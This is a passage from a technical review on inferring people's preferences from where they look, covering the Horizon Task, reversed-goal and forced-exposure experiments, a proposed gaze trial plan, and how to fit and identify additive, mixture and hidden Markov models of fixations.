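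Information is worth more to a person who can use it several times. An experimenter can therefore change the value of information, without changing payoffs or uncertainty, by telling participants how many choices remain. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues gave the Horizon Task to 82 students in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020). When one slot machine was less familiar than the other, the students chose it 51.5% of the time with one choice left and 54.9% of the time with six left (p = 0.084).

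That difference is small and hard to measure in one person. With 40 such games at each horizon, its standard error from chance alone is 11 percentage points, about three times the average effect. The horizon also affected how much the students' choices depended on value. When the machines were equally familiar, the students picked the one with the lower average 28.8% of the time with one choice left and 35.5% with six. An analyst should fit a separate β for each horizon, because a lower β makes a constant γ matter more.

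With one choice left, the students could not use anything they learned from it, yet the share of choices that went to the less familiar machine ranged from 19% to 84% across individuals. Some of that spread is chance, but Sadeghiyeh and colleagues treat the one-choice figure as a measure of uncertainty preference, separate from exploration. They found that more impatient students (those who more often took a small payment now over a larger one later) showed a smaller increase between horizons, mainly because they already chose the less familiar machine more often when they had one choice left. A small increase can therefore come from a strong attraction to uncertainty at both horizons, so researchers should report the figure for each horizon as well as the difference.

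In *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities*, Aberg, Antle and Paz (2025) had participants make choices from which they could not learn. First, 50 people learned about pairs of objects by choosing one and seeing the result. In each pair, one object gave the better of two outcomes 75% of the time and the other gave it 25% of the time. The participants then chose between new pairings of the same objects without seeing any results.

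Uncertainty still affected their choices, but it made objects less attractive. The estimated weight on uncertainty, γ, was negative both during learning and afterwards. A reanalysis of two other experiments with 100 people each gave the same result. In two of the three datasets, the avoidance was stronger once feedback stopped, and in the third there was no difference. So we can't assume that γ is zero when there is nothing to learn, or even that it is positive.

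Participants in this experiment decided how often to sample each object, and they rarely sampled the bad ones. Separating dislike of an object from dislike of uncertainty therefore depended on the learning model. Aberg and colleagues point out that showing both outcomes, or showing each option equally often regardless of choices, removes differences in uncertainty. Either method is a good way to estimate β by itself, but wouldn't help estimate γ.

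These manipulations need adapting for gaze. In the Horizon Task, people learn about a machine only by playing it, so what they learn from the last play comes too late to guide a choice. A shopper learns by looking before she chooses, so looking can help even with her last purchase. To make looking useless, the experimenter has to take the choice away from her, for example by letting a computer pick.

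Suppose γ is 1.5 when the shopper is about to buy a coffee and 0.5 when a computer will pick for her. The difference of 1.0 is information-seeking. The remaining 0.5 could be a taste for unfamiliar things or a habit, like the one that drew people's eyes to variable colours even when this worked against them. The analyst has to decide whether to count it as preference. With β = 1, counting it raises B's value relative to the familiar coffees by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, from 1.5 to 1.9.

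A learner meant to predict which coffee the shopper will enjoy once she knows them all should leave out the 0.4. A learner that picks things for her to browse might include it, but should attach it to unfamiliarity rather than to that particular coffee, because it will probably fade. Offering her a final choice between a familiar and an unfamiliar item with equal estimated value helps test whether she prefers novelty. If she takes the unfamiliar one although she can learn nothing useful from it, a taste for novelty is a reasonable explanation, unless she expects it to be better. If she only looks at it, there is little reason to call the attraction a preference.

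### Reversing the goal

*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 31 hungry people saw pairs of snacks. In the "like" condition they chose the snack they wanted to eat, and in the "dislike" condition they chose the one they wanted to avoid. The researchers had already measured how much each person would pay for each snack.

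Participants looked longer at the more valuable snack in the like condition (t(30) = 7.56) and at the less valuable one in the dislike condition (t(30) = −4.99). Gaze reversed in the same way when 32 other people had to pick the circle with more dots or the circle with fewer. Looking time still predicted choice after the researchers removed the last two fixations of each trial, so people's tendency to look at an option just before choosing it does not fully explain the effect.

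A value-only model that assumed a positive β would have ranked the snacks backwards in the dislike condition. But the reversal is useful for separating value from uncertainty, because it changes the sign of one and, we would expect, not the other. Under the additive model, an item's score is βV + γU when the shopper is choosing a coffee to keep and −βV + γU when she is choosing one to give up. With β = 1 and γ = 1.5, her looks would divide as follows:

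| Item | Choosing one to keep | Choosing one to give up |
|---|---|---|
| A (familiar, V = 2.0) | 30% | 11% |
| B (novel, V = 1.5) | 60% | 60% |
| C (familiar, V = 1.0) | 11% | 30% |

A and C swap places, while B attracts the same share under both goals. The logarithm of the ratio of looks at B to looks at A is 0.7 when she is keeping and 1.7 when she is giving up. Subtracting the second figure from the first and halving the result gives −0.5, B's true value relative to A. The average of the two figures is 1.2, and dividing it by the 0.8 difference in uncertainty gives the true γ of 1.5.

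This works even though the shopper's uncertainty about each coffee never changes, which made it impossible to recover γ from her looks under a single goal. Recovering the values doesn't require measuring her uncertainty. Anything else that attracts her eyes equally under both goals, such as a bright packet, also cancels.

The method assumes that value has an equally strong effect under both goals. If β were only 0.7 when she was giving up a coffee, the same calculation on B and A would give a γ of 1.41. Comparing two equally familiar items, A and C, can correct this. Their log ratio would be 1.0 under one goal and −0.7 under the other, so value has 70% as much influence in the second case.

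Reversal also can't separate liking from a dislike of uncertainty that affects choice, because the penalty for uncertainty changes sign along with the goal. With the earlier penalty of 0.5 per unit of uncertainty, half the difference would put B 0.9 below A instead of 0.5 below.

Sepulveda and colleagues varied the goal but did not set out to vary how well participants knew the snacks. Their results therefore support the claim that value's effect reverses with the goal, but the assumption that uncertainty has the same effect under both goals still needs testing.

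### Setting how long people look

In *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, Frömer, Callaway and colleagues (2025) controlled how long participants saw each option. Two consumer products alternated on the screen until the participant made a choice or five seconds had passed. One product appeared for about 500 milliseconds at a time and the other for about 200, regardless of how much the participant valued them.

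In experiments with 30 and 31 people, longer viewing made participants more likely to choose a product when both products were better than average, and less likely when both were worse. Viewing time had no reliable effect overall. The researchers explain this with the same kind of belief model as in the first section, in which the starting estimate is what people expect of a typical product.

This design can't estimate γ, because the participants weren't deciding where to look. It measures the effect of looking on choice, without the reverse effect of an emerging choice on looking. Forced exposure changes estimated value as well as U, so an experiment that uses it should include equal numbers of items whose value is above and below what people expect.

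Showing participants the whole range of products at the start should reduce the confound between starting expectations and information-seeking. In the first experiment, participants saw all the products twice before rating them, and the effect of viewing time changed sign close to the true average value. In the second, without the extra viewing, the effect changed sign well below the average. Frömer and colleagues suggest that these participants had not fully adjusted their expectations to the set of products.

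### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest measure of a person's uncertainty about an option is the number of times she has sampled it, n. A count is easy to check and needs no fitted model, though 1/√n is usually a better predictor than n. But a count doesn't account for noise or forgetting. In the version of the Horizon Task that Zajkowski and colleagues used, earlier payoffs did not stay on the screen, and participants gave too much weight to the most recent ones. Someone who has seen three payoffs but mostly remembers the last is less certain than you would expect from the count.

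A belief model can account for noise, forgetting and changes in the payoffs, but its uncertainty estimates depend on what the person believes about the task. Participants in the French experiment behaved as though payoffs changed on about 16% of trials, when the true figure was 4%. A model with this belief fitted to each person predicted choices better than one using the true figure, and its confidence estimates were closer to the confidence participants reported.

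Choices alone do not determine the scale of U in such a model. Doubling the noise, the drift and the starting uncertainty leaves every learning rate unchanged, while the fitted γ halves, so γU stays the same. The unknown scale therefore doesn't affect the correction to inferred values, but it makes γ harder to compare across people or tasks. The experimenter can help by setting the noise and telling participants how large it is.

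A study may also measure uncertainty with something other than the standard deviation. The French researchers defined it as one minus the probability of the most likely payoff level. By this definition, a person who thinks 30 and 50 points equally likely has the same uncertainty, 0.5, as a person who thinks 30 and 70 equally likely, although the standard deviations of their beliefs are 10 and 20 points.

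Asking people how sure they are avoids these assumptions. The French participants occasionally guessed each option's payoff level and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Their guesses matched the model's best estimate 61% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Their confidence correlated with the model's at 0.30 on average, and the correlation was statistically significant for 43 of the 56 people. However, confidence reports have their own bias, since Frömer and colleagues, like Lee and Coricelli, found that people were surest about items they rated very high or very low.

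A correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that people keep track of uncertainty, but it also implies a lot of measurement error. If the model and the reports were equally noisy and their errors were independent, using either one alone would shrink the estimate of γ to about 30% of its true size. The inferred values would then still include most of the effect of information-seeking wherever value and uncertainty were correlated. If the errors are independent, an analyst with both measures can remove this shrinkage by using one as an instrument for the other, which estimates γ only from the variation they share.

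### A trial plan for gaze

Only some of these designs have produced data on where people look. *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors* (Barkay, Gabay and Hertz, 2026) ran the Horizon Task with an eye-tracker but analysed only pupil size. The task program also rejected any choice a participant made while looking away from the centre.

| Design | Gaze data in these experiments | What a gaze version needs |
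|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task | Pupil size only (Barkay and colleagues) | Freedom to look at either option |
| Alternating forced and free choices | None | Freedom to look at either option |
| Independent schedules | Free gaze (Wise and colleagues) | Looks that can inform a choice |
| Choices without feedback | None | Experimenter control of exposure |
| Reversed goal | Free gaze (Sepulveda and colleagues) | Items that differ in familiarity |
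| Fixed viewing times | None, since the display set what people saw | A period of free looking afterwards |

The plan below combines forced exposure, a reversed goal, and a condition in which looking is useless. It estimates β and γ for one person from the first look in each of 720 short games.

Each game uses two new abstract symbols. The symbols' average payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 16, and individual payoffs vary around a symbol's average with a standard deviation of 20. Before the first game, the participant watches payoffs from several dozen symbols, so she learns to expect about 50 points.

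Each game begins with forced exposure, in which the participant sees either one or eight payoffs from each symbol, for half a second each, at the centre of the screen. Her U is 12.5 points after one payoff and 6.5 after eight. An arrow beside each payoff shows which side of the screen that symbol will occupy later, so she won't need to look just to locate it.

The experimenter chooses symbols that should leave the participant with an estimate of either 45 or 55. A single payoff of 63 and eight payoffs that average 56 both lead to an estimate of 55. To avoid deceiving anyone, the experimenter draws many symbols at random and keeps those whose payoffs give the required estimates. Each of the two symbols in a game can have either estimate and either amount of exposure, so there are 16 kinds of game. If all 16 appear equally often, the correlation between value and uncertainty is zero.

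The symbols then appear on the left and right, with time for one look. What follows depends on the condition:

| Condition | What the look reveals | What happens next | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | One more payoff from that symbol | The participant picks a symbol to keep | 240 |
| Give up | One more payoff from that symbol | The participant picks a symbol to give up | 240 |
| No choice | Nothing | The computer picks at random | 240 |

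In every condition, she earns the average payoff of the symbol she ends up with. With two symbols, giving one up is the same as keeping the other, so reversing the goal doesn't change how useful a look is. The analyst can then fit

log odds of looking left first = b + hS ± βΔV + γΔU

where ΔV and ΔU are the left symbol's value and uncertainty minus the right symbol's, and the sign before β is positive for keeping and negative for giving up. S is 1 if the previous game's first look went left and −1 if it went right, so b and h absorb a bias towards one side and a habit of repeating. The no-choice games get their own β and γ.

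Suppose β is 1 and γ is 1.5, with 10 points as one unit. The 480 games with a choice would then give 95% intervals of about 1.5 ± 0.5 for γ and 1.5 ± 0.6 for the exchange rate γ/β. This is precise enough to show that the rate exceeds 0.625, above which the value-only model ranks the new coffee over the shopper's favourite. If value and uncertainty had a correlation of 0.9, the same precision would require about 2,500 games. If γ is 0.5 when the computer picks, the estimated drop is 1.0 ± 0.8, so one person's data would barely be enough to show that usefulness matters. Averaging over 30 people would reduce the sampling error to about ±0.15.

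Participants in Barkay and colleagues' study completed 320 games in about 45 minutes. At that pace, 720 games would take about 100 minutes, so they are best split over two days.

In about one game in ten, after the look and any choice, the participant should report her estimate of each symbol's value and how sure she is. Asking earlier could influence where she looks. The analyst uses these reports to check the correlation between value and uncertainty for each participant, whose beliefs may differ from those the payoffs were meant to produce. The analyst can also compare β across games with equal exposure. If β is lower when she has seen one payoff from each symbol than when she has seen eight, the model needs a separate β for unfamiliar items.

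The resulting γ applies to abstract symbols and points, and may not carry over to choosing coffee from a shelf. An experimenter can't control what a shopper already knows about real brands, but can ask her on some trials to pick a coffee to keep and on others to pick one to give up.

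## Fitting additive and mixture models of fixations

The regression in the trial plan is an additive model for two options, with terms for value and uncertainty. It assumes that value and uncertainty both influence every look, whereas a mixture model assumes that only one of them causes each look. The two models can imply different rewards for the same fixations, so an analyst needs to know how to fit each one and how to tell which is closer to the truth.

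### One motive at a time, or both at once

Written out in full, the additive likelihood is

P(look at i) = exp(βV_i + γU_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j + γU_j)

and the mixture likelihood is

P(look at i) = π exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j) + (1 − π) exp(γU_i) / Σ_j exp(γU_j)

where π is the probability that value drives a look.

In the additive model, the shopper combines how much she expects to like each coffee and how unsure she is of it into a single score, and the scores compete for her gaze. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, fitted a model of this type to choices. On each trial, 31 people chose between two options labelled "safe" or "risky". A safe option always paid the same amount within a block, while a risky one paid amounts that varied around a fixed average, so people stayed unsure of it for longer. The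 chance of choosing option 1 was

Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, V is the difference in estimated value, RU is the difference in uncertainty, and TU is the total uncertainty of the pair. The estimates were 0.166 for w₁ and 0.175 for w₂, so a point of uncertainty raised the probability of choosing an option about as much as a point of value. The w₃ term was small but reliable, and it reduces the effect of value when the options are more uncertain. This model fitted better than versions without one or both of the uncertainty terms. Tomov and colleagues point out that it balances value against uncertainty within every choice, so the brain does not have to select one strategy or the other.

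A mixture model describes a person who selects either value or uncertainty to guide each look. The exchange rate γ/β, which measured the error of the value-only model, therefore has no meaning here. γ only sets how strongly the looks guided by uncertainty favour uncertain items.

For the three coffees, let π = 0.6, β = 1 and γ = 3. These numbers are illustrative, and this γ is not comparable with the γ = 1.5 in the additive examples.

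| Item | Value-driven looks | Uncertainty-driven looks | All looks | Chance that a look is value-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 51% | 8% | 33% | 91% |
| B (novel) | 31% | 85% | 52% | 35% |
| C (familiar) | 19% | 8% | 14% | 78% |

### How a mixture discounts a look

The last column of the table contains the responsibilities, which come from Bayes' rule. For a look at item i, the responsibility of value is

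r_i = π p_V(i) / (π p_V(i) + (1 − π) p_U(i))

where p_V and p_U are the shares in the value-driven and uncertainty-driven columns. For B this is 0.184 / (0.184 + 0.339), or 35%.

The responsibility determines how much a fixation changes the reward estimate. The derivative of the log-likelihood of a fixation on B with respect to B's value is β(1 − p_V(B)) = 0.69 in the value-only model and 0.35 × 0.69 = 0.24 in the mixture. A fixation on A is evidence against a high value for B, and in the mixture this evidence is 91% as strong as in the value-only model. Counting fixations on all three items, an analyst who knew everything except B's value would need about 3.2 times as many in the mixture as in the value-only model to estimate it equally precisely.

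The first section described an observer who considered values of 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely for B, and who then saw six of ten looks land on it. If three of the other looks went to A and one to C, the three likelihoods lead to very different conclusions:

| Likelihood | Odds in favour of 2.5 | Probability of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value-only (β = 1) | 5.8 | 85% |
| Mixture (π = 0.6, β = 1, γ = 3) | 1.0 | 50% |
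| Additive (β = 1, γ = 1.5) | 0.35 | 26% |

The additive model predicts that 60% of looks will go to B if the value is 1.5, so a 60% share matches that value. The mixture model predicts 52% if the value is 1.5 and 67% if it is 2.5, so a 60% share lies about halfway between its two predictions.

In the mixture, curiosity also directs at least 34% of the shopper's looks to B, however little she expects to like it. Lowering B's value from 0 to −1 reduces its share only from 39% to 36%, so an analyst will find it hard to tell an unfamiliar item she expects to dislike from one she expects to hate.

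In the additive model, comparisons between equally uncertain items were reliable even when no others were. They are less reliable in the mixture, because curious looks land equally often on A and C, which lowers the logarithm of their ratio of looks from 1.0 to 0.85. The order is still right, but an analyst who ignores the mixture will underestimate the gap between A and C by an amount that depends on the other items available.

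### Looks driven by position or salience

Some looks are unrelated to either motive. People tend to look at the middle of a display and make short horizontal eye movements, and a bright packet can draw the eyes of someone who neither likes it nor wonders about it. *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (Boccignone, 2016) describes work by Tatler and Vincent in which a model based only on eye-movement habits, with no information about the picture, predicted fixations better than models based on visual salience. Adding the usual directions and lengths of eye movements to a salience model raised its predictive performance from 56% to 80%.

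A third component gives these looks somewhere to go:

P(look at i) = π_V p_V(i) + π_U p_U(i) + π_S s_i

The three weights add up to 1, and s_i is the share of looks that item i would get from its position and appearance alone. Vision researchers already fit mixtures of this form. *How a distractor influences fixations during the exploration of natural scenes* models where fixations land as a weighted sum of three factors, including the scene's salience and a bell-shaped area around a distracting object, and estimates the weights from the recorded fixations. The baseline in *DeepGaze III*, a deep-learning model of eye movements, mixes the fixations of other viewers of the same image, a general bias towards the centre, and a uniform component for occasional fixations that seem random.

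Even a small uniform component protects the reward estimates from stray looks. Suppose value and curiosity together would give an item one look in 1,000. Without the uniform component, a single look at that item would be strong evidence that its estimated reward was too low. If 10% of looks fall at random on a menu of four items, that look has a 97% chance of being random, so it barely changes the estimate.

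It is best to measure s separately and hold it fixed, because a flexible third component could absorb fixations that belong to the other two. *Influence of Low-Level Stimulus Features, Task Dependent Factors, and Spatial Biases* took its position biases from an earlier experiment with 27 other viewers. It used one map of where fixations fell on the screen and another of where each fixation fell relative to the one before. For a shelf, the equivalent is to measure s in trials where all the items are equally familiar and equally liked.

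Position can instead be one more term in the additive model's score. *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* does this with a logistic regression that predicts whether people fixated a region from its salience, its closeness to the centre and the interaction of the two, with separate intercepts for each viewer and scene. The interaction matters because salient things are often in the middle of a picture. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* (Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz, 2017) identifies this overlap as a main obstacle to judging salience models. An experimenter can avoid a similar overlap between value and position by shuffling the coffees between trials.

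### Estimating the weights

The additive model is easy to fit. It is a logistic regression with several outcomes, and its log-likelihood has a single peak whenever the data identify the parameters. A mixture can have several peaks, because the analyst doesn't know which motive drove which look. Expectation-maximisation deals with the missing labels by alternating between guessing them and refitting:

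1. Choose starting values for π, γ and the item values, with β fixed at 1 to set the scale.
2. Compute the responsibility r of value for every look.
3. Set π to the average responsibility.
4. Refit the item values with the value-only model, counting each look as r looks. Refit γ on the uncertainty component, counting each look as 1 − r looks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

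Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but progress can be slow. If the analyst of the coffee data knows everything except π and starts at 0.5, the next three estimates are 0.53, 0.55 and 0.57, still short of the correct 0.6. The procedure can also stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so the analyst should run it from a dozen or more starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

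Posterior sampling gives a range of plausible parameters instead of a single best set. The sampler does not need to guess the labels, because the mixture formula already sums over the two motives, and the analyst can compute responsibilities afterwards from each draw. It also makes person-level parameters practical. A common arrangement gives person s her own weights, drawn from a distribution for the group:

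logit(π_s) ~ Normal(m_π, τ_π²) and γ_s ~ Normal(m_γ, τ_γ²)

where logit(π) is log(π/(1 − π)). The group distribution matters because one person's data say little about π. Even if everything else were known, 100 looks at the coffee menu would give a 95% interval of 0.6 ± 0.18. With a group distribution, people who have few looks borrow from the average, and people with many are left mostly to their own data.

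Priors that appear vague can strongly favour extreme cases here. With a difference in uncertainty of 0.8, as between B and the familiar coffees, a normal prior on γ with a standard deviation of 10 puts more than half its weight on curious looks that favour one coffee over another by more than 100 to 1. A standard deviation of 2 puts less than 1% there. A normal prior on logit(π) with a standard deviation of 10 puts about two thirds of its weight on values of π below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of 1.5 makes the prior on π closer to uniform between 0 and 1.

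The parameters π and γ also interact. If γ is near zero, the uncertainty component spreads looks almost evenly over the menu, so 1 − π measures random looking rather than curiosity. If π is near 1, hardly any looks carry information about γ, so its posterior is nearly the same as its prior. An estimate of π = 0.6 therefore shows that 40% of looks were information-seeking only if γ is clearly above zero. The model should also include the third component to account for random looks.

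### Counting what the menus can determine

An analyst who fits the additive model with fixed uncertainties can't determine reward, however many menus they collect. That result doesn't apply to the mixture model, but the mixture needs enough different menus. A menu of three items yields two free probabilities, and a menu of two yields one. With three items and no measure of uncertainty, the mixture has five unknowns: two differences in value, two differences in the pull of uncertainty, and π. If the analyst has measured U, γ replaces the two differences in pull, leaving four unknowns.

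| Menus | Free probabilities | Unknowns, U not measured | Unknowns, U measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One menu of three | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| All menus of two and three from three items | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All menus of two and three from four items | 14 | 7 | 5 |

A single menu doesn't provide enough information to recover the parameters. All the menus from three items provide enough equations to allow a solution, but that doesn't guarantee the solution is unique. Establishing uniqueness requires theorems, which exist for mixtures of multinomial logits, the economists' name for softmax choice models. These theorems concern choices by a population with two types of member, but the algebra is the same for fixations with two motives.

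Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, turn the question into one about polynomial equations and count the solutions with computer algebra. They prove that mixtures of two softmax models are generically identifiable, which means that the data determine the parameters except in a set of special cases with zero volume. The theorems require at least these numbers of items:

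| Menus | π unknown | π known |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 5 | 5 |
| Threes only | 4 | 4 |
| Pairs and threes | 4 | 3 |

Their worked cases for known π use π = 0.7, and they say the same procedure can check other values. So three coffees are enough if π is known. If π is unknown and the analyst has no measure of uncertainty, the theorem requires a fourth, even though three coffees give exactly as many equations as unknowns.

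Menus of three can also distinguish accounts that pairs cannot, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Adapted to gaze, the example has three coffees, X, Y and Z, with value driving half of the looks and uncertainty the other half. On one account, value doubles the pull of both X and Y relative to Z, and uncertainty halves both. On another, value doubles the pull of X and halves that of Y, while uncertainty does the opposite. Both accounts predict an even split on every pair, but on the menu of all three, Z should get 35% of the looks on the first account and 29% on the second.

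Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, also proves that failures have zero volume when π is known, for three or more items. But they exist, and the numbers in one of his examples give a striking case for three coffees. Suppose value drives a third of the looks. Two accounts of the shopper are possible:

| Account | Value-driven looks at X, Y, Z | Uncertainty-driven looks at X, Y, Z |
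|---|---|---|
| First | 40%, 40%, 20% | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| Second | 26%, 26%, 47% | 37%, 37%, 26% |

Both accounts predict a third of the looks for each coffee on the full menu, an even split between X and Y, and 50.8% for X or Y against Z. No number of fixations on any menu of these coffees can therefore distinguish them, yet Z is her least favourite on the first account and her favourite on the second. Measuring U does not by itself distinguish them either. If X and Y are equally uncertain and Z is more uncertain, the first account requires a positive γ and the second a negative one. If the analyst lets γ take either sign, there are still two solutions, even though there are five free probabilities and only three unknowns.

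Experiments can produce the special cases even though these have zero volume, because the failure depends on X and Y being alike in both value and uncertainty, and experimenters match items on purpose. Data from near a special case also give very imprecise estimates. Adding a fourth item that differs from the others in both value and uncertainty is an easy precaution. Tang conjectures, from numerical experiments, that every mixture over four or more items is identifiable when π is known.

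The trial plan of the previous section has a similar weakness, because it uses pairs of symbols with only two levels of value and two of uncertainty. In a mixture, when the symbols differ only in value, the share of looks at the more valuable one exceeds one half by π times some function of β. When they differ only in uncertainty, the share at the more uncertain one exceeds one half by (1 − π) times some function of γ. When they differ in both, the two amounts add or subtract. All the pairs together therefore give two numbers for three unknowns, and π could take almost any value. A third level of value, such as symbols with an estimate of 65, or some games with three symbols, would fix this.

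### Why the components need names

If nothing distinguishes the two components, we can't tell from the data which is which. Swapping the two sets of scores and replacing π by 1 − π leaves every prediction the same, which is why Zhang and colleagues' theorem for unknown π ends with exactly two solutions. This problem, called label-switching, can ruin a posterior average without any warning. If a sampler spends half its time in each arrangement, the average for π will be 0.5 when the true value is 0.6, and the average scores for each coffee will mix liking with curiosity.

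Measuring U normally prevents the swap, because the uncertainty component must then give equal shares to equally uncertain items. A and C have the same uncertainty, but value-driven looks favour A by 51% to 19%. After a swap, the uncertainty component could not reproduce that difference for any γ. The menu should therefore include at least one pair of items with equal uncertainty and different values. If value rose or fell linearly with uncertainty across the items, the components could still be swapped, and measuring U would not help.

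*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns anyone fitting these mixtures to rankings to interpret the learned parameters very carefully. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by repeatedly using a softmax to choose the next item from those that remain. *MoPLEx* (2026), which uses such mixtures to represent groups of people with different preferences, reports that a mixture of k of these models is not identifiable when the rankings contain 2k − 1 items or fewer. In its example, two equal groups rank four responses ABCD and BADC, but rankings of any three responses look exactly the same as if the groups had ranked all four ABDC and BACD. In a test with a small language model, longer rankings made it possible to recover the true groups.

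In a mixture model, a ranking is more informative than separate choices because all its steps come from the same group. A sequence of fixations should likewise be more informative than separate fixations if one motive lasts for several of them. An analyst who treats each fixation as an independent draw from the mixture loses that information.

### Telling the models apart

In the additive model, the odds of looking at A rather than B don't depend on the other items, but in a mixture they do, because a new item takes looks from each component separately. The table below gives these odds for the mixture parameters used above. The last column gives the number of independent fixations needed on each of the two menus for an 80% chance of detecting the change from {A, B} at the 5% level.

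| Menu | Odds of A against B | Fixations per menu |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | – |
| Adding C (V = 1, U = 0.2) | 0.64 | 15,000 |
| Adding a novel coffee (V = 1, U = 1) | 0.86 | 1,600 |
| Adding a novel coffee she expects less from (V = 0, U = 1) | 0.90 | 970 |
| Adding four coffees of that kind | 1.16 | 340 |

The familiar coffee C competes mainly for value-driven looks, which make up most of A's looks, so A loses a few. A second novel coffee splits the curiosity-driven looks that had gone almost entirely to B, so B loses many more. The most informative coffees to add are unfamiliar and unattractive, because they compete with B and hardly at all with A. With four of them on the shelf, A gets more looks than B, although neither coffee has changed.

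If each look has a 40% chance of staying on the same item out of habit, as in the earlier example, the required numbers more than double. The test is practical with a few hundred trials if the additions are well chosen, but additions like C make it hopeless.

A shift in the odds counts against the additive model, but it does not prove that the person has two motives. Tang cites McFadden and Train's result that a mixture of softmax models can approximate any random utility model, in which people pick the option with the highest value after random variation. So a mixture will fit many patterns that have nothing to do with curiosity. The odds can also shift if a person's looks depend on how much each one would help the coming choice.

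Differences between people are a more ordinary cause of a mixture pattern. Suppose 60% of shoppers look only according to value and 40% only according to uncertainty. Their pooled looks follow the mixture formula exactly, even though no individual mixes the two. To test whether one person mixes them, the analyst has to show the same person both menus and compare her odds on each. If the shift appears only in the pooled data, the analyst should instead give each person her own β and γ in an additive model.

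The extra term in Tomov and colleagues' model suggests another rival to the mixture, in which value counts for less when the whole menu is uncertain. Adding a novel coffee then changes the odds even though every look still depends on one combined score. If the weight on value is inversely proportional to the menu's total uncertainty, a second novel coffee makes A's higher value matter less and lowers the odds of A by about 13%, whereas in the mixture it raises them by about 25%.

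Displays with only two options can also distinguish the additive model from the mixture. The additive model adds the effects of value and uncertainty on the log-odds scale, and the mixture adds them on the probability scale. If first looks follow the additive model with the weights assumed in the trial plan, they go to the more valuable symbol 73% of the time when only value differs, and to the more uncertain one 71% of the time when only uncertainty differs. A symbol that is both more valuable and more uncertain gets 87% of first looks. A mixture that matched the first two figures would predict 73 + 71 − 50 = 94%. Detecting that difference takes about 780 looks in each of the three kinds of game. The plan supplies 120 of each per person from the games with a choice, so about seven people would be needed.

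### Weights that change during a trial

So far π has been constant, but the number-stream experiment of Lee and colleagues suggests that people look around first and concentrate on value later. The simplest extension lets π depend on the time t since the trial began:

logit(π_t) = a + bt

A positive b means that value-driven looks become more common. If π rises from 0.3 at the start to 0.8 at the end, the chance that a look at B is value-driven rises from 13% to 59%. A late look should therefore count more than four times as much towards the person's liking for B as an early one. The very last looks need separate treatment, since gaze settles on the chosen item while she is choosing.

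This extension still draws the motive separately for each look. A hidden Markov model lets the motive persist by treating it as an unobserved state that may change between looks with fixed probabilities. Each state has its own pattern of looks, here p_V and p_U. The forward-backward algorithm then uses the whole sequence to compute the probability of each state at each look.

For example, suppose a value-driven look follows another with probability 0.9, and an uncertainty-driven look follows another with probability 0.85. Over a long recording, 60% of looks are still value-driven. But the neighbours of a look now affect how the analyst should read it:

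| Sequence | Chance that the middle look, at B, is value-driven |
|---|---|
| B alone, neighbours unknown | 35% |
| A, B, A | 85% |
| B, B, B | 11% |

If she looks at B between two looks at the favourite, she is probably comparing things she might buy, whereas if she looks at B three times in a row, she is probably inspecting it. Expectation-maximisation can fit this model too, using the forward-backward probabilities instead of the responsibilities and adding a step to re-estimate the chances of switching.

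Most published hidden Markov models of gaze have a different kind of state. In the standard toolbox, as *Idiosyncratic Eye‐Movement Patterns to Faces Are Associated With Differences in Neural Processing* describes it, each hidden state is a region of the image, such as the area around the eyes in a face, and the transitions are jumps between regions. *Impact of mask use on face recognition* fitted two of these models to each participant, one for faces with masks and one for faces without, and grouped the participants by their patterns. Such a model describes where a person looks and in what order, but its states don't represent reasons for looking.

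Switching hidden Markov models come closer. They add a higher level of states, each with its own rules for moving between regions. Chan and Coutrot (2017), in *Classifying Eye Gaze Patterns and Inferring Individual Preferences Using Hidden Markov Models*, applied one to gaze in a task where people chose what they preferred. They found two high-level behaviours, which they call exploration and decision-making, and could also infer people's preferences from the fitted models. Guérin-Dugué, Salomone and Campagne (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Segmentation of Eye Movements During Complex Decision Making*, used the same approach on gaze recorded while people decided whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right. They fitted models with two or three high-level states to each person's fixation positions, leaving out reaction times so that they could later compare the phases with reaction times.

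These results are good evidence that gaze during a decision has phases that an algorithm can find, but weaker evidence about motives, because the researchers named the phases after seeing them. A phase of wide-ranging looks could reflect curiosity or a habit of scanning from left to right first. The version proposed here ties one state to measured uncertainty in advance, so the label can be tested against the data. It also needs a term for staying on the same item, as people often did in the smartphone study. Without it, the model would attribute three looks at B in a row to curiosity when the shopper's eyes had simply not moved on.

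## Modelling fixations as efficient information gathering

Additive and mixture models treat value and uncertainty as separate influences on gaze, each with its own weight. An optimal-sampling model has no such weights and instead assumes that a person looks wherever another look is most likely to improve the coming choice, after allowing for the time and effort of looking. Value and uncertainty still affect gaze, but only by changing how useful a look is. The model complicates reward inference because, with only two options, where a person looks may reveal nothing about which one she prefers.

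### How the model works

In the model of Callaway and colleagues, a person starts each trial with the same bell-shaped belief about every item's value. Every 100 milliseconds, she either looks at one item and takes a sample of its value, as in the first section, or stops and chooses the item with the highest estimate. Her payoff is the value of the item she chooses, minus a small amount for each sample and an extra amount each time she switches to a different item.

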